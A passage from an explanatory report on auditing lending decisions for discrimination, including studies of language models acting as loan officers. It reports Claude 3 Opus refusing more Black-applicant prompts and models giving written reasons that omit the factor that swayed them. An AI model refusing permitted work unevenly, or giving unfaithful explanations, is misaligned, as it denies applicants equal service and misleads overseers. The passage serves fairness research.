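
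| | White version denied | White version approved |
|---|---|---|
| Black version denied | 420 | 60 |
| Black version approved | 30 | 490 |

In 1,000 matched pairs, the model denies 480 Black versions and 450 White versions, so the paired gap is 3 percentage points. The two versions get different decisions in 90 pairs, or 9%.

McNemar's test uses only the pairs that change. If the name had no systematic effect, a changed pair would be equally likely to go either way, and the tester would expect about 45 in each direction. Write b for the pairs denied only in the Black version and c for those denied only in the White version:

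statistic = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (60 − 30)² / (60 + 30) = 900 / 90 = 10

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 in about 5% of tests, and a value of at least 10 in fewer than one test in 500. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 1.1 to 4.9 points. When very few pairs change, it is safer to use an exact version of the test based on coin-toss probabilities.

Analysing by pair makes a large difference to the result, because applicants' finances vary a great deal and pairing removes that variation from the comparison. A tester who instead treated the 2,000 decisions as coming from 2,000 unrelated people would get a statistic of about 1.8 and conclude that the gap could easily be chance.

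The gap and the share of changed pairs should be reported separately. If 45 pairs had changed in each direction, the gap and the statistic would both be zero, but the outcome would still have depended on the name for 90 applicants. If 330 pairs had changed one way and 300 the other, the gap would again be 3 points, but the statistic would fall to 1.4. The model's unreliability would then be a more urgent problem than the gap, because its decision would have changed in 63% of pairs.

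Treating every pair as independent can make results look stronger than they are. A tester who runs 100 base applications under ten pairs of names has 1,000 pairs but only 100 independent sets of finances, and should calculate the uncertainty by base application. Testing many subgroups also makes false positives more likely. With 15 independent tests and no bias, there is a 54% chance that at least one result is significant at the 5% level. *Hidden in the Reasons* ran 15 comparisons by state and racial group for each model and prompt, and corrected for the number of tests.

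### Prices and credit-score equivalents

To measure the price gap, the tester subtracts the White version's interest rate from the Black version's in each pair, then averages the differences. The standard error is the standard deviation of those differences divided by the square root of the number of pairs. In the example, the model approves both versions in 490 pairs. If the Black versions' rates are 0.12 percentage points higher on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the standard error is 0.036 and the 95% interval runs from 0.05 to 0.19 points. Fees belong in the comparison too, as the Howard quote illustrates. The price gap leaves out the 60 applicants whom the model refused only in the Black version, so the tester should report it next to the approval gap.

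A gap in approvals is easier to judge when the tester converts it into credit-score points. The question is how much higher the Black version's credit score would have to be for the model to approve both versions equally often. Near the cut-off, a good approximation is

offset = approval gap / change in approval rate per credit-score point

If a 10-point increase in credit score raises the approval rate by 2 percentage points, a 15-point increase would offset a 3-percentage-point approval gap. Measuring this offset requires varying the credit score as well as the racial signal. Bowen and colleagues did so, according to *Hidden in the Reasons*, by making 6,000 applications from 1,000 real mortgage records. The offset can mislead when a model gives credit scores little weight. If a 10-point increase raised the approval rate by only 0.2 percentage points, offsetting the same gap would take 150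 points. The offset is best reported with the approval gap and the range of scores tested.

### Matching real applicants to each other

If a model receives no name, postcode or other field that the tester can sensibly change, the tester can match real applicants instead. This requires records of many applicants, which lenders and regulators have but outsiders usually lack.

In *FlipTest*, Black, Yeom and Fredrikson (2019) match every member of one group to a counterpart in the other. They use optimal transport, a mathematical method that chooses all the matches together to minimize the average difference between matched people. Suppose three women earn $30,000, $40,000 and $50,000, and three men earn $40,000, $50,000 and $60,000. If difference is measured as the squared gap in income, the method matches each woman to the man who earns $10,000 more. Matching the two pairs with identical incomes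 would leave the woman on $30,000 with the man on $60,000, and the average squared gap would be three times as large.

A lender that requires an income of $45,000 approves one woman and two men. The woman who earns $40,000 is refused while her male counterpart is approved, which puts her in what Black, Yeom and Fredrikson call the negative flipset. The positive flipset contains women who are approved while their counterparts are refused, and here it is empty. A "transparency report" ranks the fields by how much and how consistently they differ between people in a flipset and their counterparts. In this example, income would rank first.

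If the groups are the same size and the matching is exact, the difference in size between the two flipsets only reproduces the difference in approval rates. The flipsets are more useful for showing who is affected when the overall rates look equal. In one artificial hiring dataset, an algorithm designed to equalise hiring rates favoured women with long hair over women with short hair, because hair length had become a proxy for sex.

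The researchers also planted a bias to test whether the method would find it. They used Chicago arrest records to build a model that predicted involvement in violent crime and relied heavily on past drug arrests. The model marked 3,683 Black people as high risk, and 1,290 of them had White counterparts marked as low risk. The opposite flipset contained only 4 people. The transparency report correctly ranked drug arrests first.

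Exact matching is slow and unstable on large datasets, so FlipTest uses a neural network to approximate it. When the network was trained to map one distribution to an identical one, where nobody should flip, it still put about 3% of the data in each flipset. The 1,290 people in the larger Chicago flipset were also about 3% of the Black people in the data, so the evidence of bias there comes more from the imbalance between 1,290 and 4 than from the size of the larger flipset.

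Situation testing starts from a single applicant. The tester finds the k most similar applicants in her own group and the k most similar in the other group, then compares their refusal rates. If the lender refused 9 of the 15 nearest women and 3 of the 15 nearest men, the difference is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, put a one-sided 95% lower limit on it:

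lower limit = (p₁ − p₂) − 1.645 × √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / k]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates. The lower limit is 0.13, so the tester would flag the case for investigation.

Alvarez and Ruggieri compared this method with a causal version on 5,000 artificial loan applicants, of whom 1,712 were women. The bank approved anyone whose salary plus five times their account balance exceeded $225,000. It ignored sex, but the researchers had generated the data so that being a woman lowered an applicant's salary and balance. The causal version estimates what a woman's salary and balance would have been if she were a man, then looks for men with similar figures. For one woman earning $35,000, it looked for men earning about $50,800. With 15 neighbours in each group, ordinary situation testing found 55 possible cases of discrimination, and the causal version found 288, including all 55.

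The 55 cases are somewhat suspect because the bank's rule ignored sex, so a man and a woman with identical finances would always have got the same decision. Ordinary situation testing could find a difference only because the nearest men were not quite identical to the women. In these cases, the women's average salary and balance come to about $224,800 under the bank's formula, below the cut-off, and the men's to about $227,900, above it. Increasing the number of neighbours to 250 in each group made the error worse, raising the count from 55 to 204. A tester can catch this error by checking whether the neighbours' finances differ systematically, or by rejecting neighbours who are too far away.

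The other cases depend on the causal model. Alvarez and Ruggieri knew exactly how sex affected salaries because they had generated the data, but a lender would have to assume this effect. Their experiments also support testing combinations of attributes directly. When they tested for sex and race discrimination separately and required evidence of both, they missed cases that they found by treating people in both protected groups as a group of their own.

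## Experiments on large language models acting as loan officers

A large language model reads a loan application as text, so it can respond to a name or an address that a scorecard would never receive. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024) and *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (Cook and Kazinnik, 2025) both treat underwriting by an off-the-shelf model as a test case, since lenders don't normally work this way. Approvals and interest rates are easy to compare, and a bias in them could also affect other tasks, such as summarising files or talking to customers.

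In an early experiment of this kind, *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), Anthropic tested its own model, Claude 2.0, on 70 types of decision. In some settings, the model was more likely to favour women and non-white people, and less likely to favour older people. Telling it that discrimination is illegal, or asking it to think about avoiding discrimination before deciding, reduced both effects. Several later experiments on lending found bias against Black applicants instead.

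### When the file states the applicant's race

Bowen and colleagues' paper first appeared in 2024, and the figures here come from its August 2025 revision. The researchers started with 1,000 real home-loan applications filed in 2022. Because the public records omit credit scores, they made three versions of each application, with scores of 640, 715 and 790. They sent each version to the model twice, once with the applicant labelled Black and once labelled White, for a total of 6,000 prompts. Each prompt included the income, debts, loan size, property value and state. They asked the model to approve (1) or deny (0) the loan and to choose one of 15 interest rates between 3% and 10%.

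GPT-4 Turbo, the study's main model, approved 96% of the White versions and 87% of the Black ones, a gap of 8.5 percentage points before rounding. It also charged Black applicants interest rates 35 basis points (0.35 percentage points) higher. The gaps were largest for weak applications. At a credit score of 654, the approval gap was 13.3 percentage points and the rate gap was 47 basis points. On a typical $334,000 mortgage, a 47-basis-point gap adds about $35,700 in interest over 30 years.

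Labeling an application "Black" lowered GPT-4 Turbo's approval rate by 7.7 percentage points compared with an identical application that gave no race. The label "Hispanic" lowered it by 1.2 points, and "White" raised it by 0.8. Most of the gap between Black and white applicants therefore came from the penalty for the "Black" label. The model also approved 70-year-olds 1.6 points less often than 30-year-olds and charged them interest rates 17 basis points higher. There was no significant difference between men and women.

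They then ran the same 6,000 prompts through seven other models that were available in the spring of 2024:

| Model | White versions approved | Black versions approved | Extra interest for Black applicants (basis points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 97% | 96% | 19 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 84% | 74% | 24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 100% | 7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 99% | 99% | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 74% | 42% | 47 |
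| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2024) | 90% | 82% | 37 |
| GPT-4 | 87% | 87% | 9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 96% | 87% | 35 |

All eight models charged Black applicants higher interest rates, but the approval gap ranged from zero to 32 percentage points. Llama 3 70B approved nearly everyone, so a tester who looked only at approvals would have missed its gap in interest rates. More capable models were not reliably fairer. Claude 3 Opus, for example, had a much wider approval gap than the smaller Claude 3 Sonnet.

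The table's approval rates count only the prompts Opus answered. It answered nearly every prompt about a White applicant but only 74% of those about a Black applicant, even though the researchers tried up to ten times. When its reply length was not limited, it often objected to receiving the applicant's race at all. Counting all the prompts, about 84% of the White versions and 55% of the Black versions ended in an approval. A lender's software would have to handle the unanswered files somehow, and a delay for Black applicants alone would itself be a difference in treatment.

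Averaged across the models, a Black applicant would need a credit score about 52 points higher than a white applicant's to have the same chance of approval, and about 22 points higher to get the same interest rate. The approval average excludes Llama 3 8B, which approved everyone. The approval gap varies widely between models, and for GPT-4 Turbo it is about 120 points.

The 120-point figure, unlike the 8.5-percentage-point approval gap, depends on how the gap is converted into credit-score points. Bowen and colleagues divided the gap by the average effect of credit score across both groups, but credit score affected GPT-4 Turbo's decisions far more for Black applicants. An extra 61 points raised their approval rate by 6.7 percentage points, compared with 1.9 for White applicants. The effect for Black applicants seems the better divisor for estimating how much higher a Black applicant's score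 would have to be to close the gap, and it gives about 77 points.

Cook and Kazinnik tested five open models, meaning models that anyone can download and inspect. The models had between 7 billion and 104 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. The researchers simulated 197 mortgage applicants whose finances resembled those of real ones in one Federal Reserve district. Each model priced a loan for a Black and a White version of every applicant. The short file gave only race and credit score, and the longer one added income, loan size, debts and the loan's share of the property's value. The table shows the average extra interest for the Black version, in basis points:

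| Model | Short file | Longer file |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13 | 32 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 20 | 14 |
| Command R | −97 | 23 |
| Command R+ | 10 | 16 |

Cook and Kazinnik conclude that fuller files generally narrow the gap. With fuller files, the two versions got different rates less often in four of the five models. But the average gap shrank in only three models and grew in two, and in Command R it went from a large discount for Black applicants to a surcharge. So a lender can't assume that more financial detail will remove a gap, or that a test on a short file predicts the results for a long one.

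The paper compares these figures with a gap of 6.5 basis points that Popick found in an earlier study of real mortgage rates, after allowing for applicants' finances. With the longer file, four of the five models show a larger gap. The comparison is loose because Popick compared different people, and the gap may still reflect differences in their finances that the study didn't capture.

Small changes to the prompt also affected the rates Mistral set. With the short file, it charged Black applicants 31 basis points more when the prompt said it was a White loan officer, and 37 basis points less when the prompt said it was a Black one. With the longer file, it charged them 14 basis points more as a White officer and 7 more as a Black one. With the short file, Mistral also charged Black applicants with low scores higher rates, even though it was more confident about approving them.

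### Names, colleges and neighbourhoods

Few lenders would put an applicant's race in a prompt, but the prompt may well include a name. Bowen and colleagues therefore repeated their test with names that more than 80% of people in a survey had read as Black or as White. GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap fell from 8.5 points to 1.3, and its rate gap fell from 35 basis points to 10. Both gaps remained statistically significant.

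In another version of the experiment, the researchers changed the applicant's city, using the cities with the highest and lowest Black share of residents in each state. The rate gap was 6 basis points, and the approval gap was too small to distinguish from chance. In twelve states, the two cities' Black shares differed by less than 5 percentage points, so the test probably understates the response to cities that differ sharply. The researchers tested names and cities only on GPT-4 Turbo, so the consistent rate gap across eight models applies only to stated race.

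Cook and Kazinnik used colleges as the signal, comparing Howard University with Brigham Young University (BYU). With the longer file, the Howard graduate paid between 1 and 16 basis points more, depending on the model. Nearly all of BYU's students belong to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, so this comparison changes the applicant's likely religion along with their race. The researchers looked inside one model and found that the college names produced a strong response on a measure they had built from racial labels. This is good evidence that the model associates the colleges with race, but it doesn't show that this association set the price rather than something else about the colleges.

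Another test of names found almost no gap. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), two Bank of England researchers writing in their own capacity, built 1,500 pairs from 15 Black-associated and 15 White-associated names for a preliminary paper, *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*. Gemma 3, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters, approved 27.3% of the White-name versions and 27.1% of the Black-name versions. The decision differed in only 22 pairs, 12 favoring the White name and 10 the Black name, and the gap was not statistically significant under McNemar's test. Its 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to +0.7 points, which excludes a gap as large as GPT-4 Turbo's.

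The files in this test were less realistic than those of Bowen and colleagues. Tripathy and Buckmann drew incomes of $40,000 to $150,000 and loans of $200,000 to $1 million at random, with credit scores that started at 300. Many of these applicants would have been denied under any name. The researchers partly addressed this by also measuring how strongly the model preferred "approve" to "deny", which could shift even when the decision didn't. They found no gap in that measure either. Two other open models, Qwen2.5 14B and Llama 3.1 8B, gave similarly even results.

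*Hidden in the Reasons* found the largest gaps involving a proxy. It tested four open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on 8,373 refused applications, placing each application in a mostly minority neighbourhood and in a mostly White one. Llama 3.1 8B refused 54.7% of New York applications in mostly Hispanic neighbourhoods and 34.0% of the same applications in mostly White ones, a gap of 20.6 percentage points before rounding. Averaged across five states and three minority groups, the gap was 12.0 points for this model, 8.8 for a version of Llama adapted to finance, 4.1 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.6 for Mistral.

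These figures probably overstate what a lender would see. The prompt gave the neighbourhood's minority share as a percentage, which is almost as explicit as a racial label, and a lender has no obvious reason to include it. The file contained no credit score, savings or employment history, so the models may also have relied more on the neighbourhood, as noted in the study. Refused applications tend to be weak, and Bowen and colleagues found that gaps widen as applications get weaker. The neighbourhood's relative income changed too, but the 10% tolerance seems too small to explain a 20-point gap by itself.

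Llama 3.1 8B appears in three of these studies, with very different results. It charged Black applicants 59 basis points more on a short file that stated their race and 5 more on a longer one. It treated applicants with Black and White names alike, but refused applications from minority neighbourhoods 12 percentage points more often in a separate test. The choice of test evidently matters at least as much as the choice of model, so a lender can't apply a published result to its own system unless its prompt and files are very similar to those in the study.

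### Different reasons for the same refusal

American lenders must give refused applicants specific reasons, which tell them what to fix before reapplying and what errors to dispute. *Hidden in the Reasons* asked each model to choose its reasons from the nine standard codes that mortgage lenders report. It then compared the codes in pairs where the model had refused both versions of the application, which differed only in neighbourhood.

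Mistral showed almost no gap in its decisions but a large one in the reasons it gave. For New York applications, it gave an average of 3.47 reasons when the neighbourhood was mostly Hispanic and 2.56 when it was mostly White. It chose the code "Other" in 51.3% of the Hispanic-neighbourhood refusals and 7.7% of the rest. That code gives an applicant nothing specific to correct or contest.

The other models showed different patterns. In the same New York comparison, Llama 3.1 8B gave inadequate collateral as the reason for 39.7% of refusals in Hispanic neighbourhoods and 25.4% in White ones, although the loan was the same share of the property's value in both. The finance version of Llama gave a lack of cash as the reason for 35.3% and 18.0% respectively, although the prompts contained no information about the applicant's savings.

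The models do not seem to have simply learned how real lenders explain refusals. The study measured the overlap between each model's codes and the lender's by dividing the number of codes both used by the number either used. The average overlap ranged from 0.21 to 0.40. Some of that mismatch is inevitable, because the lender had seen a credit report and the model hadn't. But when the neighbourhood changed from White to minority, the reasons the models added were mostly ones the lender had not given. Earlier research also found that lenders cite collateral less often for applicants of colour than for comparable White applicants, the reverse of what the models did.

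A model's stated reasons may also leave out whatever changed its decision. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) presents an automated search for such cases. A language model reads 30 sample applications and suggests features that might sway a decision. For each feature, the search generates two versions of each application, one with the feature and one without, and sends both to the model under test. The search reports a feature if it has a statistically significant effect on decisions, after correction for the number of features tested, and if the model cites it in at most 30% of its written reasoning on pairs that received different decisions.

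Religion was one of the features found to affect the model's decisions. Across 2,500 synthetic loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often. In the matched pairs where the decision changed, only 12.4% of the responses treated religion as a factor. In one pair, the model described the applicant's debt as an insurmountable problem in one version and said that good credit outweighed the same level of debt in the other. A compliance officer would have found nothing wrong with either explanation alone and would have needed to compare the two to see the problem.

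The search can find features that a tester wouldn't think of. Across loans, hiring and university admissions, it found that models responded to Spanish fluency and to the formality of the writing. It also produces some odd applicant files, such as one for a Hindu applicant named Miguel Garcia. Arcuschin and colleagues leave open whether any particular response is unfair. Deciding that might take a lawyer's opinion when the response is to formal writing, but hardly when a loan decision responds to religion.

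### Telling the model not to discriminate

The simplest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt. Bowen and colleagues put "You should use no bias in making this decision" before each of their two questions. GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap disappeared at every credit score, but the interest rate gap fell only from 35 basis points to 14. Black applicants' rates fell by about 32 basis points and White applicants' by 11. This is better for borrowers than raising everyone to the higher rate, though a lender would have to check that the lower rates still covered its losses.

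The effect depended on the wording of the instruction. Telling the model to comply with fair lending law removed about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the interest rate gap. The researchers tried both instructions only on GPT-4 Turbo and only with stated race, so they didn't test whether "use no bias" also works when a name implies race.

*Hidden in the Reasons* tried three instructions on its four models and got much less encouraging results:

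- An order to be fair and obey the Equal Credit Opportunity Act widened Qwen's average gap from 4.1 points to 6.8.
- An order to ignore the neighbourhood's racial make-up and other characteristics cut Llama 3.1 8B's gap from 12.0 points to 5.6, but barely helped the finance version and slightly widened Qwen's gap.
- Casting the model as a fair-lending examiner raised Llama 3.1 8B's gap to 14.1 points and the finance version's from 8.8 to 9.7. It narrowed Qwen's slightly, to 3.8.

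The instructions also changed the reasons the models gave for refusals. When told to be fair, Qwen gave an average of 4.39 reasons for applicants in Black neighbourhoods in Illinois and 5.21 for the matched versions in White neighbourhoods. The lower count is not clearly an improvement, because Qwen chose "Other" in 68.1% of the refusals for Black neighbourhoods and 41.7% of those for White neighbourhoods, a wider gap than without the instruction (61.1% and 46.2%). Llama 3.1 8B began to cite credit history more often for minority neighbourhoods, even when told to ignore the neighbourhood.

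The instruction probably worked much better in one study than in the other partly because the signals differed. Bowen and colleagues' prompt had a line that began "Race:", so it was obvious what "no bias" referred to. In the other study, the neighbourhood's minority share appeared next to its relative income and may have looked like ordinary information about the property. This explanation fits the result for Llama 3.1 8B, which improved only, or at least most, when the instruction named the neighbourhood. It doesn't fit the result for Qwen, whose gap grew slightly under the same instruction.

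The models differed too. GPT-4 Turbo was among the most capable commercial models of its day, and models with 7 or 8 billion parameters tend to follow instructions less reliably. Missing credit data may also have contributed. A model told to disregard race can rely on a credit score instead, if one is provided. Apart from the neighbourhood, the models in *Hidden in the Reasons* had only income, debts, loan size and a few similar facts to use.

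The studies also formatted their prompts differently. Bowen and colleagues repeated their instruction immediately before each question. *Hidden in the Reasons* put its instructions in the system message, a block of general directions that comes before the application, and wrapped every prompt in a chat format that three of its models had not been trained on. The study warns that this may have changed how much weight the models gave the instructions, and recommends rerunning the test with each model's own format.

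The published results can't show how much each of these causes contributes to the disagreement, because the two studies differ in all of them at once. Changing one at a time would help separate them. For example, a researcher could give the small models a stated race and a credit score, or give a leading commercial model the neighbourhood files. Until someone does, a lender should treat an anti-bias instruction like any other change to its model and rerun the matched pairs with it in place, checking prices and reasons as well as approvals.

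Cook and Kazinnik are more sceptical of instructions than Bowen and colleagues, because they worry that an instruction may mask a bias without removing it. They base this concern on an examination of how models represent race internally, not on a test of an instruction. A masked bias matters to applicants only if it might come back and affect decisions.

### Changing what happens inside the model

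As a language model reads a file, each of its layers turns the text into a long list of numbers, called activations. With an open model, a researcher can read these numbers and alter them before the next layer uses them. Cook and Kazinnik used this to try to remove the influence of race:

1. They wrote pairs of sentences that differed only in the words "Black" and "white", such as a sentence about a man with good credit applying for a loan.
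2. They recorded the activations for both sentences at every layer and subtracted one set from the other.
3. They boiled these differences down to a single direction for each layer, using a standard statistical method that finds the main pattern in a set of differences.
4. While the model processed an application, they added a multiple of that direction to its activations:

adjusted activations = original activations + α × race direction

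The size of α sets the strength of the push, and its sign sets the direction. The researchers tried values from −0.2 to 0.2 and kept the one that made the average difference between Black and White versions smallest, regardless of which version paid more.

With the longer file and a stated race, the average difference fell from 32.4 basis points to 9.5 in Llama 3.1 70B and from 14 to 3.9 in Mistral, but only from 6.5 to 6.1 in Llama 3.1 8B. Across all 20 combinations of model, file and signal, the average reduction was about 33%, and the largest was about 72%. The method reduced the difference more for stated race (about 40% on average) than for colleges (about 28%). In one case, Mistral with the short file and the college signal, the average difference nearly halved, but the number of applicants who got different rates rose from 58 to 72.

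These results probably overstate the reduction in the gap somewhat. The search chose α to minimise the gap on the simulated applications and could choose zero, so the average gap on those applications could not grow. A lender would need to test the chosen α on new applications.

A more serious problem is that the researchers adjusted only one group's applications at a time. A lender doing the same would need to know each applicant's race and run the model differently for Black and White applicants, which looks very much like disparate treatment. The method also doesn't guarantee that anyone gets a better deal. In Mistral with the short file, the chosen adjustment closed the gap by raising White applicants' rates to the level Black applicants were paying. A version that adjusted every file the same way would be easier to defend, and it would be worth knowing how much of the 33% it kept.

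Tripathy and Buckmann used the same kind of intervention to test whether Gemma, whose decisions looked fair, still carried information about race that could affect those decisions. They compared the model's activations for the two versions of each application. The average difference grew from layer to layer until just before the end, then nearly vanished in the final layer. Two names from the same racial group produced much smaller differences.

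The researchers then took 32 White-name applications that Gemma had approved and pushed the activations towards the Black-name average. In some of the middle layers, a push 40 times the average difference turned nearly all the approvals into refusals. Pushing refused Black-name applications towards the White-name average rarely produced an approval. Qwen2.5 14B also reacted unevenly, but its decisions on Black-name applications were easier to change. Llama 3.1 8B stopped giving coherent answers when pushed, so its results provide little evidence either way.

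This shows that information linked to the names can change decisions if someone amplifies it enough. It is weaker evidence about ordinary use, because the average difference was only about 1% of the size of the activations, and multiplying it by 40 changes them more than any name on an application would. The comparison with names from the same racial group would also be more convincing if the changes to the activations were equal in size, since the differences between those names are smaller and should have less effect.

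Still, the hidden information matters to a lender that plans to change its prompt or retrain its model. Tripathy and Buckmann found that rewording the instructions, without mentioning race, or retraining a tiny part of the model could open a wide approval gap between the same groups of names. They recommend that auditors test a model's internals as well as its decisions. Testing the internals requires an open model or the developer's help. A lender using a commercial model over the internet can at least rerun its matched pairs whenever it changes the prompt.

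### Newer models and fuller files

Most of the lending results above come from models released in 2023 and 2024, or from small open ones. Arcuschin and colleagues tested more recent models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and Claude Sonnet 4. On their hiring task, every unexplained shift by sex favoured women and every one by race favoured Black candidates, by roughly 3 to 5 percentage points. A lender would have no right to favour or penalise a group this way.

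Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a report for the Manhattan Institute think tank, asked 20 models to choose between two people in 12 situations where being chosen was an advantage, including a mortgage application. Each pair of documents appeared twice, with the names and labels swapped the second time. The models chose the woman in 56.4% of cases overall, and the difference was significant in every situation except two medical ones. They chose White candidates very slightly less often than others, but that difference disappeared when Rozado removed the stated ethnicity and left only the names. The models also chose the first candidate listed in 57.2% of cases, an effect about as large as that of being a woman.

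Lenders usually decide applications one at a time, so the order effect would matter mainly if a lender used a model to rank applicants against each other. Rozado also cites earlier work in which models treated men and women more evenly when they assessed each candidate separately. He pools his ethnicity results across all 12 situations, so there is no separate figure for mortgages.

The tasks in these experiments changed along with the models, and Claude 2.0 already tended to favour women and non-white people in 2023, so the evidence doesn't yet show that models have gone from penalising minorities to slightly favouring them. All of these models have newer successors, whose behaviour a lender would need to test directly.

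Testing with better loan files matters as much as testing newer models. Bowen and colleagues improved the files by matching 1,000 approved mortgages to records that contained the borrowers' true credit scores. When the prompt left out race, GPT-4 Turbo suggested rates 30 basis points higher for Black borrowers, but the gap fell to a statistically insignificant 5.5 basis points once the researchers accounted for credit score, debts and the loan's share of the property's value. When the prompt included each borrower's true race, the gap was 68 basis points before the same adjustment and 43 after it. So, at least for prices on approved loans, withholding race removed most of the gap that the borrowers' finances didn't explain.

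Bowen and colleagues argue that the remaining 43 points make no commercial sense, because Black and White borrowers in the sample fell behind on payments at similar rates. That part of the argument is less secure, because the estimated difference in late payment has a standard error of more than 4 percentage points, while only about 10% of all borrowers fell behind. The sample could easily have missed a difference in either direction that was large enough to matter to a lender.

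## Group gaps in real applications and loans

A tester who has only real applicants' records can compare outcomes across groups, but must then decide how much of the difference matters. There are several ways to decide, and they can give opposite answers about the same lender.

Suppose a lender receives 600 applications from group A and 400 from group B. Its score sorts them into four bands:

| Chance of repaying | Group A | Group B |
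|---|---|---|
| 90% | 360 | 80 |
| 80% | 120 | 80 |
| 60% | 60 | 40 |
| 40% | 60 | 200 |

The lender approves applicants in the top two bands, regardless of group. The score doesn't use group as an input, so an attribute flip doesn't change it.

### Measuring the gap

The adverse impact ratio (AIR) compares approval rates. The lender approves 480 of the 600 people in group A and 160 of the 400 in group B:

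AIR = approval rate of group B / approval rate of group A = 40% / 80% = 0.5

The ratio depends on the cut-off. It would be 0.33 if the lender approved only the top band and 0.56 if it approved the top three. The ratio also depends on which outcome the tester counts. Group B's refusal rate is three times group A's, which sounds worse than an AIR of 0.5 but describes the same decisions. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) points out that for a model that predicts default, a ratio above 1 is adverse.

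The standardized mean difference (SMD) uses the scores themselves, so it doesn't change with the cut-off:

SMD = (average of group B − average of group A) / standard deviation

The average chance of repaying is 80% in group A and 60% in group B, and the standard deviation across all 1,000 applicants is 20.9 percentage points, so the SMD is −20 / 20.9 = −0.96. Some testers divide by the typical standard deviation within each group instead, which gives −1.08 here. The SMD also works for interest rates and loan sizes, where there is no approval rate to compare.

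Neither measure considers who would have repaid. Equal opportunity does, by requiring

P(approved | would repay, group A) = P(approved | would repay, group B)

In group A, 480 people would repay and the lender approves 420 of them, or 87.5%. In group B, 240 would repay and it approves 136, or 56.7%. Kumar, Hines and Dickerson (2022), in *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms*, consider this measure close to the approach in American credit cases, where higher courts generally expect a comparison of qualified applicants. A stricter version, equalized odds, also compares approval rates among people who would default, which are 50% in group A and 15% in group B.

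Calibration starts from the score and asks whether it means the same thing in both groups:

P(repays | score s, group A) = P(repays | score s, group B) = s

The lender passes, because in each group 80% of the people in the 80% band repay. But a calibrated score can still be used to discriminate, as Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*. A bank could ignore income and credit history and score people only by neighbourhood. If group A all lived in one district and group B in another, everyone in group A would score 80% and everyone in group B 60%. Both scores would be right on average. With a cut-off of 80%, the bank would approve all of group A and refuse all of group B, including the 80 people with a 90% chance of repaying.

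A regression-adjusted gap compares applicants who look alike on paper. The tester fits an equation such as

approved = α + β × (in group B) + γ × (risk factors) + error

and reads off β, the difference in approval rates that the risk factors don't explain. In our example, β is zero if the tester knows each applicant's band, since the lender treats everyone in a band the same way. But suppose the tester knows only who is in the bottom band. Among everyone else, the lender approves 89% of group A and 80% of group B, because more of group B's applicants are in the 60% band. The regression then reports an unexplained gap of 6.8 percentage points against group B, and the lender has done nothing to cause it.

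Adjusting for too much hides real discrimination. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) gives the example of a lender that redlines, meaning it refuses loans in minority neighbourhoods. A tester who adjusts for neighbourhood will find no racial gap, because the lender discriminates by neighbourhood.

The last measure is profit. Suppose each loan lasts a year and a borrower who defaults pays nothing back. With a chance of repaying p and an interest rate r, the lender's expected return is

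expected return = p × (1 + r) − 1

To earn 8% on every loan, the lender has to charge 20% in the top band and 35% in the second. Group B's borrowers then pay 27.5% on average and group A's pay 23.75%, but both groups return 8%. The profit test checks whether the groups' returns differ. If group B's borrowers in the second band actually repaid only 75% of the time, the lender would earn 1.25% on them and 4.6% on group B as a whole. It would be undercharging group B for its risk, even though group B paid the higher average rate.

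### Why the measures conflict

Three of these quantities are tied together by arithmetic. Within any group,

share of repayers approved = approval rate × repayment rate among approved loans / repayment rate of all applicants

In group B, the lender approves 56.7% of the applicants who would repay (0.40 × 0.85 / 0.60). The 0.60 is the share of all group B applicants who would repay, and the same share in group A is 0.80. The lender can't change these shares by moving a cut-off. If it approves the same share of applicants in both groups, and the same share of those who would repay, then the repayment rate among group B's approved loans must be three-quarters of group A's.

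In the next table, the lender keeps its decisions for group A and changes those for group B until one measure is equal for both groups. When the lender approves only part of a band, it picks people from that band at random.

| | Approval rate | Repayers approved | Default among approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| Group B, same cut-off | 40% | 56.7% | 15% |
| Group B, equal approval rates | 80% | 86.7% | 35% |
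| Group B, equal opportunity | 81% | 87.5% | 35.4% |
| Group B, equal default rates | 27% | 38.9% | 12.5% |

To achieve equal opportunity, the lender has to approve 125 members of group B who each have a 40% chance of repaying, while refusing 60 members of group A who each have a 60% chance. The lender would then be using group membership to make decisions, so an attribute flip would show a gap. Not all of the extra loans would help the borrowers, since 75 of the 125 would default.

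Corbett-Davies and Goel conclude that lenders should usually estimate risk as accurately as possible and apply one cut-off to everyone. They think unequal error rates are to be expected when risk is distributed differently in two groups. They allow exceptions, such as when a lender sets different standards to improve the long-run distribution of wealth. Kumar and colleagues cite the legal scholar Deborah Hellman's rationale for calibration, that everyone is entitled to be judged by the most accurate test available. Kumar and colleagues reply that this rationale fits poorly with disparate impact, which is about how outcomes are distributed, and that credit law focuses more on refusals of good applicants than on approvals of bad ones.

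The single cut-off seems the better rule for a given score, but its results depend heavily on the score's accuracy. Our lender wrongly refuses 104 of the 240 people in group B who would repay, and 60 of the 480 in group A. With a perfect score, it would refuse none of them. Approval rates would be 80% for group A and 60% for group B, and the AIR would rise from 0.5 to 0.75 without any change in standards. So some of the gap comes from the lender's lack of information, and better data on applicants with thin files can reduce that part. The rest reflects a real difference in repayment, whose causes may include discrimination by employers or other lenders.

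### Why default rates mislead

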